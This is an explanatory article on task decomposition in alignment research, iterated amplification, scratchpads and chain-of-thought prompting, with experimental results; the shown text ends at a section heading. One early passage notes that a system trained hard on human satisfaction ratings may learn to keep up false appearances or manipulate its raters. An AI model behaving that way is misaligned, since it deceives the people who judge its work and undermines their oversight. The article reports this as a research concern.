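# Chain-of-thought prompting and language model cascades: breaking tasks into steps a model can run

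## Task decomposition in alignment research before prompting

Task decomposition means splitting a problem into smaller problems, solving those, and combining the results. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that large language models, which are programs trained to continue text, could do much of this when prompted. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt leads the model to write intermediate steps in ordinary language before its answer. A language model cascade joins several runs of a model into one program, sometimes with tools such as a search engine. AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers were interested in both techniques because they had been planning since about 2016 to break hard tasks into steps that a person could check. They intended to give the steps to teams of people or to models trained for the purpose.

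### Work too hard for one person to judge

Training a machine learning system requires a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. Software can compute it for a game of Go, and a person can provide it for image labelling. They called other tasks "beyond human scale", such as economic policy and the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such a task, or take in enough of it to tell whether a machine has done it well.

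One way around this is to wait for results, but that is slow. A transit planner, for example, waits ten years for each data point on how a system turned out. Another is to use a proxy such as users' satisfaction ratings, which are easy to collect and correlate fairly well with long-term benefit until a system is trained hard on them. The system may then learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate the people who give the ratings. Alignment researchers cared about this problem because a judge who cannot follow the work ends up rewarding whatever looks good.

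The proposed solution assumes that a person can break a given piece of a large task into smaller pieces, and can do the smallest pieces unaided. Christiano and Amodei stated both assumptions in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). For example, the task "defend a collection of servers and routers" can be split into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. At the lowest level, a person decides whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

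### Factored cognition

Whether thinking can be divided this way is an empirical question, and the non-profit research lab Ought made it a main project under the name factored cognition. Ought (2018) described the idea as breaking the work of answering a hard question into "small, mostly context-free pieces", which people can supervise without knowing the big picture. The limit on context is the demanding part, because each worker sees only one subquestion and the material that came with it, whereas everyone on an ordinary team can read the brief.

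One small example is a question from Ought's *What we do and why* (2019): how many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a species of frog?

- First subquestion: what is the volume of an adult frog of this species?
- Second subquestion: what is the volume of one of its cells?
- Reassembly: divide the first answer by the second.

The person who estimates the frog's volume doesn't need to know what the estimate is for. Someone who cannot answer directly can split the question again, perhaps into the frog's mass and the density of its tissue. Dividing the frog's volume by a cell's volume assumes that cells fill the whole frog, and neither of the people estimating the volumes can notice that assumption.

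For most questions, the answers to subquestions are harder to combine. Christiano and colleagues sketched how to compare two designs for a public transit system by asking about usefulness, cost and possible risks. Usefulness splits further into the needs of particular groups of riders, likely capacity, and speed and reliability. Somebody then has to weigh a cheaper design against one with fewer delays, which arithmetic alone can't settle. They hoped a model would learn such value judgements from the way people combined the answers.

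Ought tested the idea on people. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Participants generally had 90 seconds for each subquestion. Ought reported that groups needed at least one to two hours for questions that take one person five to ten minutes. In a second series, programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical puzzles, leaving notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. That result is hard to interpret because some of the participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Ought called the experiments exploratory, and its founder said only that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

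By 2019 Ought had turned from producing answers to judging them, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, each of which started a new contest with a new judge. One tree of these contests ran for over two months, with 22 people and 195 assignments, without reaching a verdict. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

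### HCH and amplification

The alignment proposals used the tree to define what a trained model should imitate. They did not plan to run the trees in full, which would have taken too many resources.

The ideal version comes from a blog post of January 2016. Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, when the post reappeared on the forum LessWrong, imagined a man named Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". If H(Q, M) stands for the answer a person gives to question Q when free to put subquestions to a system M, then HCH is a system that satisfies

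HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH).

Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be, though he acknowledged that it had many problems.

One problem is that the equation may not determine an answer. If Hugh passes every question along unchanged, the chain never ends and no one works on the question. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, suggested that Hugh answer what he can and otherwise delegate only parts of the question. Christiano agreed that without some ordering of this kind, the equation has a whole class of solutions. Another commenter, cousin_it, had described an unpleasant one, in which the answer brainwashes each reader into returning the same answer.

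The deeper dispute was about what such a tree could accomplish. If each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions, a tree with ten levels uses about 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could pass along references to bulky material, and added that most people were less optimistic. In reply, cousin_it said that one day is too short for anyone in the tree to become fluent even in calculus. So Christiano's guess, which nobody could test by running the experiment, requires an understanding of relativity that no single member of the tree has.

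Amplification turns the ideal into a training procedure. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a compact definition: Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Engineers train M to imitate Amp(M), put the improved model back in the human's hands, and repeat:

M₁ ≈ H alone, M₂ ≈ Amp(M₁), M₃ ≈ Amp(M₂), and so on.

If the imitation were perfect, each round would add a level to the tree, and amplification would leave HCH unchanged. Each round needs only one person and a few runs of the model, far less than running the whole tree, because the model has already learned to imitate the levels below.

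In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, the overseer H reads a question Q and asks a subquestion Q₁, which the model X answers with A₁. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H writes the final answer A. A second model, H′, learns to predict H's choices so that H isn't needed every time, and X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers. At first X answers at random and H can handle only easy questions. Once X has learned to answer those, H can use X's answers to work out slightly harder ones.

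One of their test tasks shows how this works. The system receives a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another place, and has to say where item x lands after 13 applications. H asks where x lands after six applications and gets y, then asks where y lands after six more and gets z. Finally, H looks up σ(z). Two subquestions and one lookup replace thirteen lookups, and X can answer the subquestions because it has already learned to answer questions about fewer applications.

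Once trained, X answers in one go, without using the tree. It may reach its answer in a way quite unlike the decomposition that produced its training data. Human judgement shapes what X learns to output, but X produces no list of steps for anyone to inspect.

### Where the steps came from

Christiano and colleagues used a fixed algorithm instead of a human as H in these experiments. They wrote one to split up each of their five toy tasks, and training used it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn the same tasks. Amplification did nearly as well without seeing any correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. These results are good evidence that the training loop is stable when the decomposition is right, but, as the three researchers pointed out, they provide no evidence about whether people can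 decompose interesting problems.

Ought took the opposite approach, using real people and hardly any machine learning, because it judged the systems of 2019 not advanced enough for open-ended reasoning. It also ran two side projects in which it fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on examples of task decomposition. The first tackled questions such as which role the actress who played Martha Alston had in *Finding Nemo*. The system split each question, sent the parts to Google and combined the results, answering about 30% of such questions correctly. The second used estimation problems like the one about the frog, and the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. This is a harsh measure because a question can have several good splits. But Ought also found that GPT-2 could learn from these demonstrations only when the data followed a rigid format, and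 it called the results weak evidence.

### Pretrained language models and prompts

GPT-2 had a more general ability, which those projects used only as a starting point for further training. A language model of this kind works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that the token that really came next in a huge body of text gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what precedes it:

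p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A program generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token from this distribution, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these become about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. At any temperature above zero, two calls with the same input can return different text.

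A prompt is the text given to a language model as input. A model that has learned to continue web pages will often continue a question with an answer, and Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested this ability in GPT-2. Given a document and questions about it, the model scored 55 on CoQA, a reading test, which matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the test's roughly 127,000 training examples. It did poorly on some other tasks, scoring 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

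The turning point was GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and they tested it without further training on any task. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt held only an instruction in plain language. In the few-shot setting, it also held as many solved examples, or exemplars, as fitted into the model's 2,048-token limit, typically between 10 and 100. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one exemplar and 71.2% with many. The last score was higher than fine-tuned systems had reached under the same conditions. Exemplars also tended to help large models more than small ones. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the exemplars or recognises one from its training, though the practical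 effect for users was the same.

Given exemplars, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error but multiplied them correctly only 29.2% of the time. It scored 21.3% on problems that combined single-digit operations, such as 9 × (7 + 5). It could easily add 7 and 5, but the test required the final number straight after the question, so the model could not write down 12 before multiplying by 9.

Brown and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for whole answers, but a prompt can also ask for part of one. To find how many cells a frog has, a user can ask which quantities would determine the number, ask for each quantity in a separate call, then paste in the results and ask the model to divide. The same fixed weights fill both roles in Christiano's scheme, the overseer who splits the question and the assistant who answers the parts. Ought later wrote programs of this kind and called them "recipes" in *Factored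 Cognition*. In 2019, getting a model to propose subquestions had required a specially formatted dataset and a round of fine-tuning. After GPT-3, a researcher could try the same thing with a sentence of instruction or a few examples, and find out within minutes whether the steps were any good.

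## Scratchpads: training a model to write intermediate steps

One remedy for GPT-3's trouble with multi-step arithmetic is to train a model on worked solutions so that it learns to write down its intermediate results. The text a model writes before its answer is called its reasoning trace. A scratchpad is a reasoning trace in a fixed format, which the model learns from examples.

### Learning from worked solutions

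The idea is older than GPT-3. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a rationale that explained the solution in writing. Their network had to write the rationale before it chose an option. It generated a small program whose output was the rationale, one operation at a time, such as copying a word, multiplying two numbers or storing a result. A program that goes straight from question to answer is very hard to find because there are so many candidates. The rationales make the search easier because each number in them is only an operation or two away from the numbers before it.

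The system answered 36.4% of the test questions correctly. Three networks with more conventional designs also wrote rationales first, but scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing among five options. So writing out steps barely helped a network that couldn't do the arithmetic in them. Even the first system mostly solved problems that took one or two operations, such as how many cakes make 120 slices at ten slices each.

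Four years later, researchers could start from a pretrained model. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. It became a standard test of reasoning. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The sample solution finds 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, then 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, then 96 / 16 = 6 each. People wrote the problems and explained the solutions in their own words. After fine-tuning on these solutions, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the test problems, using a calculator for the arithmetic. The same model solved 5.2% when it was fine-tuned to give only the final answer.

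Cobbe and colleagues were mainly interested in verifiers, models that score finished solutions. They estimated that fine-tuning alone, on the same training set, would need a model with 10¹⁶ weights to reach 80%. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion weights that reached 81.5%, using a verifier and a large supply of synthetic problems with solutions in Python.

The drop from 20.6% to 5.2% has two possible explanations. The model may have learned more from worked solutions because they contain more information than bare answers. Or writing out the steps may itself help the model while it answers.

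### The scratchpad format

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) named the scratchpad in *Show Your Work*. They used pretrained Google models with between 2 million and 137 billion weights and changed only the training text, not the models' design. Each training example had an input, such as a sum, and a target, which contained the working between two markers and then the answer. At test time, the model got only the input and had to produce the working and the answer.

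For 29 + 57, the target runs as follows, with "C:" marking the carry:

| Text the model writes | How it follows |
|---|---|
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | Copy the question and set the carry to 0 |
| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 + 7 + 0 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so put 8 in front of the 6 and carry 0 |
| `0 8 6` | Put the last carry in front |
| `8 6` | Drop the leading zero to give the answer |

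The model doesn't need to work out 9 + 7 again to write the third line. The carry is already in the text as a token, so the model only has to find 2, 5 and 1 and add them. Each line takes a single-digit addition and some copying, however long the numbers are.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved the task, while models without one failed even at the largest size. On sums of nine- or ten-digit numbers, which were not in the training data, models with a scratchpad improved steadily with size and those without one failed completely.

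They then took a model that had learned to use the scratchpad and trained it further to give answers directly. It did no better than a model that had never seen the steps. This points to the second explanation, since the extra information in training seems to help little unless the model also writes out the steps when it answers.

The next task was to evaluate polynomials. For −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the scratchpad listed the terms as −7, 7 and 5, then gave the total, 5. The most ambitious task was to predict what a Python program would output. Here the scratchpad traced the program's execution, showing each line as it ran, followed by the current values of all the variables. Some programs were synthetic and others came from MBPP, a set of 1,000 short programming problems with solutions.

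| Task and training | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, 137-billion-weight model, four exemplars | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, 8-billion-weight model, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Synthetic Python, three exemplars | 11% | 26.5% |
| Synthetic Python, fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |
| MBPP, fine-tuned on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| MBPP, with 17,000 more programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |
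| MBPP, with two larger sets of code as well | not tried | 26.6% |

The 26.5% for synthetic Python depends on lenient scoring, because the model kept using the wrong name for its final variable and would have scored about zero under the original rule. On real programs, the scratchpad did worse than direct answering when training data was scarce. It did better than direct answering after the researchers had the model write thousands of new programs and ran them in a real Python interpreter, which produced correct traces without human effort. The last row shows that more traces help, but not how much of the 26.6% is due to the scratchpad, because Nye and colleagues trained no direct-answer model on the larger sets. The model in that row reproduced the whole trace exactly for about 42% of individual test inputs.

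### Fixed computation per token

Nye and colleagues thought the scratchpad helped because of how transformers work. The transformer is the neural network design behind GPT-3 and nearly all language models since. It passes every input, whether the question is easy or hard, through the same number of layers. Each layer uses only the output of the layer below at the same or earlier positions in the text. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper.

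In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper limits on the number of basic operations that have to follow one another in a single pass, between one token and the next. For Gemma 3, a family of Google models, the limits were 4,490 operations for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest. These limits are generous for some tasks, because a network can do vast numbers of operations in parallel at each stage. For example, it can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the 500 results in pairs, and so on.

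Writing intermediate steps gets around the limit because each new token becomes input to the first layer, carrying a result from the top layer with it. A trace of 500 tokens therefore gives the model 500 passes, each able to build on the last.

Tracking five cards through a long series of shuffles is a good test because there is no known way to do it in a fixed number of parallel rounds. He and colleagues trained small transformers on the mathematical equivalent, with 60 possible arrangements and series of 8 to 128 shuffles. Models that wrote down the arrangement after every shuffle were right at every length. Without written steps, accuracy dropped sharply once the series was too long for the model's depth, and models with more layers could handle longer series. Models that wrote fewer steps than there were shuffles also failed to solve the task.

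The argument depends on the design of the network. A model that loops its layers, or feeds its internal vectors back in without turning them into words, can do long serial computations that leave no text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeded a depth of 17,000 on a similar measure, and that depth had grown slowly over several years. There is less evidence about closed models, but they quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

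### What the number of steps makes possible

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turned this intuition into theorems. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens that a transformer may write before answering. CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve within that allowance. They compared it with the Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems such a machine can solve within a given number of steps or a given amount of tape, ignoring constant factors. The main result is

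TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

along with a second upper limit: a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in roughly t(n)² + n² steps.

The left-hand side means that t(n) written tokens are enough to imitate t(n) steps of a Turing machine, which Merrill and Sabharwal proved by construction. For each step, one token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the past moves to find its place on the tape, then finds the most recent token that records a symbol written there. The scratchpad for 29 + 57 is a simple case of this, with the carry as the machine's state.

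What this allows depends on how t(n) grows:

| Written steps | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates |
| About log n | At most those that need memory of about log n |
| About n | At least everything that a Turing machine can do in about n steps, which includes all that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
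| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proofs assume that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision. The constructions, which show what transformers can do, also assume some departures from standard practice. Attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on others, must spread its weight evenly over the positions it selects and exclude the current one. The network must also be able to normalise a chosen part of its internal vector. The upper limits on what transformers can do hold without these departures.

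The later paper *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that a logarithmic number of steps adds very little, because it leaves a transformer inside TC⁰. It also reports a proof that transformers with ordinary attention can imitate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited. As of August 2026, however, nobody had shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Almost no one expects the two to be equal, but if they were, the table would no longer separate a transformer that writes intermediate steps from one that doesn't.

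In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how short a trace can be for parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. They proved that in a simplified model where each attention head attends to just one position, the number of written steps must grow in proportion to the string's length. Their experiments with ordinary transformers agreed reasonably well. On strings of up to 500 bits, models could skip some of the running totals but needed to write down at least about one in three.

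These theorems don't explain the addition results. Addition, multiplication and parity are all in TC⁰, so a suitable transformer could in principle do any of them without writing intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their constructions show what a transformer can express, which training may not find. Amiri and colleagues cite earlier work that gives a fairly convincing explanation of this gap for parity. Because changing any one bit can flip the answer, the weights that compute parity in one pass are so finely balanced that training seldom reaches them, whereas a written running total makes each step depend on only a few tokens. Addition is much less sensitive to single bits, so the failure of Nye and colleagues' models on eight-digit sums needs another explanation, perhaps to do with how much data they had.

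### Where scratchpads break

A mistake in a scratchpad becomes part of the input to everything after it. If a model writes "C: 0" on the second line of 29 + 57, it will then correctly add 2, 5 and 0 and arrive at 76 instead of 86. The format has no line for correcting earlier mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same thing in word problems, where solutions that went off course "quickly become unrecoverable". If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, ten steps in a row are right about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37%. But Nye and colleagues pointed out that writing steps down also keeps small numerical errors inside the network from building up from step to step, because a written digit is exactly 6 or exactly 7.

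Length is another constraint. The trace of a program repeats the values of its variables after every line, so a loop that runs a hundred times produces a long trace. The models in *Show Your Work* could generate at most 512 tokens, and the correct traces fit within that limit for only 212 of the 500 MBPP test tasks. All the MBPP scores above are for those 212. Later models have far longer limits, but a long trace still requires a pass through the network for each token.

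The hardest problem was generalising to longer inputs. A person who can add eight-digit numbers on paper can add twenty-digit ones, and models with scratchpads had some modest success on nine and ten digits, which suggested that they might learn in the same way. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested this on parity and on short programs that set variables to true or false. Models fine-tuned without a scratchpad were nearly perfect at the lengths seen in training but did poorly at longer ones, and a model with 64 billion weights generalised no better than one with 244 million. Models fine-tuned with a scratchpad failed in much the same way.

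On strings longer than those in training, models got even the first few steps wrong, although their training had covered the same steps on shorter strings. Anil and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned which bits to attend to, and that the extra bits interfered. Padding the training examples helped but only partly fixed the problem.

When Anil and colleagues put a few worked scratchpads in the prompt of a large pretrained model, accuracy fell much more slowly as problems got longer than it did with fine-tuning. Larger models also did better than smaller ones. They suggested that a model may learn some skills from examples in its prompt that it would not learn from fine-tuning, even with unlimited data.

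## Chain-of-thought prompting within a single call

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows a pretrained model a few problems solved step by step in ordinary language, or just asks it for steps. The model then writes its reasoning and its answer in one call, meaning one run on one prompt. This requires no further training and does not use the fixed format of a scratchpad.

Suppose a clinic orders 12 boxes of 24 masks. It uses 75 masks in the first week and twice as many in the second. How many remain? The clinic starts with 12 × 24 = 288 masks, uses 75 and then 150, and has 288 − 75 − 150 = 63 left. Here are two prompts for this problem, each with one exemplar:

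| Part of the text | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar question | A baker fills 3 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 10 rolls. How many are left? | The same |
| Exemplar answer | The answer is 14. | Three trays of 8 rolls make 24 rolls. The baker sells 10, and 24 − 10 = 14. The answer is 14. |
| New question | The clinic's masks | The same |
| Likely continuation | "The answer is" and a number | 12 boxes of 24 masks make 288 masks. The clinic uses 75, then 2 × 75 = 150. 288 − 75 − 150 = 63. The answer is 63. |

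The model continues the pattern in its prompt. After the direct prompt, it has to get from the question to 63 in the few passes that produce the answer's tokens. After the chain-of-thought prompt, 288 and 150 are already in the text when the model subtracts, just as the carry is in a scratchpad for addition. The division into steps isn't fixed, though, and the model could equally well add 75 and 150 first, then subtract 225 from 288.

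### Gains by model size and by task

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the method. They wrote eight exemplars by hand and used the same eight for four different sets of arithmetic word problems. They trained nothing, and always took the model's most likely next token. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, the set of school word problems:

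| Model | Weights (billions) | Direct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3, tuned to follow instructions | 6.7 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, tuned to follow instructions | 175 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex (OpenAI, trained on code) | not stated | 19.7% | 63.1% |

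The previous best score was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on thousands of worked solutions and paired with a verifier. PaLM and Codex beat that score with only eight exemplars.

Chain-of-thought prompting made small models slightly worse. They wrote fluent steps that made no sense and based their answers on them. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a gain at roughly 100 billion weights, although in their own results PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion. To see what size added, they read 45 of the 62-billion-weight model's mistakes. It had misunderstood the question in 20 of them and left out a step in 18. Asked how many 6-inch pieces come from 4 feet of wire, it multiplied 4 by 6. The largest PaLM first converted the wire's length to 48 inches and got 8. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the threshold has since come down because developers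 now fine-tune models to write chains of thought.

The gain also depended on the number of steps in a problem. On one-step arithmetic problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt, while on a set that needs several steps, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Results outside arithmetic were mixed. PaLM rose from 49.0% to 65.3% on working out dates and from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, but only from 78.1% to 79.9% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The large GPT-3 model's score on CommonsenseQA fell by six points.

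Another task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". With exemplars of two words each, PaLM was almost perfect on two-word names, but scored 94.8% on three words and 63.0% on four. This is well below what a child who understood the rule would score, but better than direct prompting, which failed on the longer names.

The wording of the exemplars had a small effect on some tasks and a large effect on others. When three of the researchers each wrote their own reasoning for the same questions, LaMDA's GSM8K score ranged from 14.3% to 17.6%, depending on who had written the exemplars. On a task about tracking coin flips, it ranged from 71.4% to 99.6%. Two of the researchers could not write any exemplars that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote a set that worked perfectly.

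### Three rival explanations

Wei and colleagues tested whether something simpler than step-by-step reasoning could account for the gain. They changed what the exemplars showed and ran LaMDA again. Applied to the masks, the variants and their scores were:

| Exemplars lead the model to write | For the masks | GSM8K | MAWPS (easier problems) | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 63 | 6.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
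| An equation, then the answer | 12 × 24 − 75 − 2 × 75 = 63 | 5.4% | 50.1% | not tested |
| Dots, then the answer | ........ 63 | 6.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 63, because 12 × 24 = 288 ... | 6.1% | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 12 × 24 = 288 ... 63 | 14.3% | 57.9% | 77.5% |

Prompting the model for only an equation gave about half the gain of a chain of thought on the easier problems and none on GSM8K, where turning the question into an equation is itself the hard part. The benefit therefore doesn't come just from having an equation to evaluate. In one problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which wrongly multiplies minutes by a percentage. The expression happens to equal 9, the right answer, but the model evaluated it as 6. With a chain of thought,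 it calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 and then 4 + 5 = 9.

The dots test whether extra computation is enough. One dot for each character of the equation gave the model more passes before it answered, but it did no better. Unlike a written step, a dot is the same token whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry 288 back to the first layer. LaMDA had only seen the dots in a prompt, so a model trained to use them might still benefit.

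Putting the reasoning after the answer in the worked exemplars tests whether they help merely by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. The prompt contains the same text, but the gain disappears, so the model has to write out its own steps before it answers. Nye and colleagues had found the same with scratchpads.

LaMDA's gain on GSM8K was under eight points to begin with, so these differences are small there. The last-letter results are much more clear-cut.

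### Prompting without exemplars

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the exemplars. Their procedure has two stages:

1. The prompt contains the question about the masks, followed by "Let's think step by step." The model continues with its reasoning.
2. A second prompt repeats all of that text, reasoning included, and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a program picks out the first number.

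Strictly speaking, this takes two calls, but the second only extracts the final answer from the first call's output. Examples in the prompt make the second call unnecessary because they show the model how to end its answer.

With the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 model, the results were:

| Prompt | MultiArith (several steps) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight exemplars with bare answers | 33.8% | 15.6% |
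| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight exemplars with reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| Both | 92.8% | 51.5% |

So one sentence, the same for every task, produced most of the gain that eight hand-written solutions did. PaLM improved by a similar amount, from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The sentence did not improve scores on two sets of easy arithmetic problems, and it lowered the score on CommonsenseQA by about four points. A few of the reported gains came from the wording of the second prompt. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with one wording. With the plainer "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it.

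Other phrases worked to varying degrees on MultiArith. "First," reached 77.3%, "Let's think" 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." 18.8%, about the same as with no phrase. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%. Phrases helped when they got the model to start laying out steps. Without exemplars, the model sometimes restated the question instead of solving it, or reached the right answer and then continued to a wrong one.

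### What exemplars teach

If a phrase does nearly as well as eight solutions, it isn't obvious that a model learns how to solve the problems from the solutions. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this by corrupting the reasoning in the solutions. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct reasoning is 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. In the corrupted version, the sister has 10 more than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39, with no explanation of the 6. Every exemplar in the prompt was corrupted in a similar way. Other versions kept valid reasoning but scrambled its order, or replaced it with reasoning about a different problem. The researchers tested these prompts on 800 GSM8K problems with the same GPT-3 model.

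| Reasoning in the exemplars | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid, but on the topic and in order | 39.5% |
| Numbers and sentences out of order | 23.1% |
| About a different problem | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues report that exemplars with invalid reasoning kept 80–90% of the performance on various measures. The share of the gain over direct prompting is more telling. On GSM8K it was about 73%, which is still a lot for exemplars that contain no valid method. When the model got a problem right with these exemplars, its own steps were almost always sound. It had picked up from them that it should write relevant steps in a sensible order, and it could already do the arithmetic.

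Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, tested other changes to the exemplars, using the PaLM model with 62 billion weights. The model scored 10.1% on GSM8K with direct prompting and 27.4% with a chain of thought. Replacing the numbers in the exemplars with Greek letters, so that someone "started with α toys", lowered the chain-of-thought score only slightly, to 25.7%. Using false sums such as 5 + 3 = 7 lowered it to 24.4%. But exemplars containing only equations scored 10.0%, no better than direct prompting. The words seem to help the model connect a question to the quantities in it. For example, with ordinary exemplars it could count the legs in a pet shop by writing that dogs have four and birds two, but with bare equations it added up the animals instead.

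False content greatly reduced accuracy in one of their tasks, judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. Correct exemplars, which name the athlete's sport, name the sport that the activity belongs to, and compare them, raised the score from 71.1% to 93.7%. Exemplars that named the wrong sports lowered it to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. False content probably did more harm here than in addition because a model has already learned what addition is, while in the sports task the exemplars define the test it should apply.

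Exemplars mostly bring out a skill that the model picked up in pretraining and are much less reliable for teaching a new one. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) reports a test in which the exemplars demonstrated a general procedure for solving a classical planning problem. The gains disappeared quickly once the test problems were more general than the exemplars, even though the same procedure would have solved them. Prompts written for a very narrow class of problem did better but took much more human work to write.

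This complicates the hopes alignment researchers had for decomposition. Someone who writes a chain-of-thought exemplar has less influence over what the model does than the overseer in amplification was meant to have. They can get the model to write steps, but at least in arithmetic, the model largely determines what those steps are.

### How much the prompt still adds

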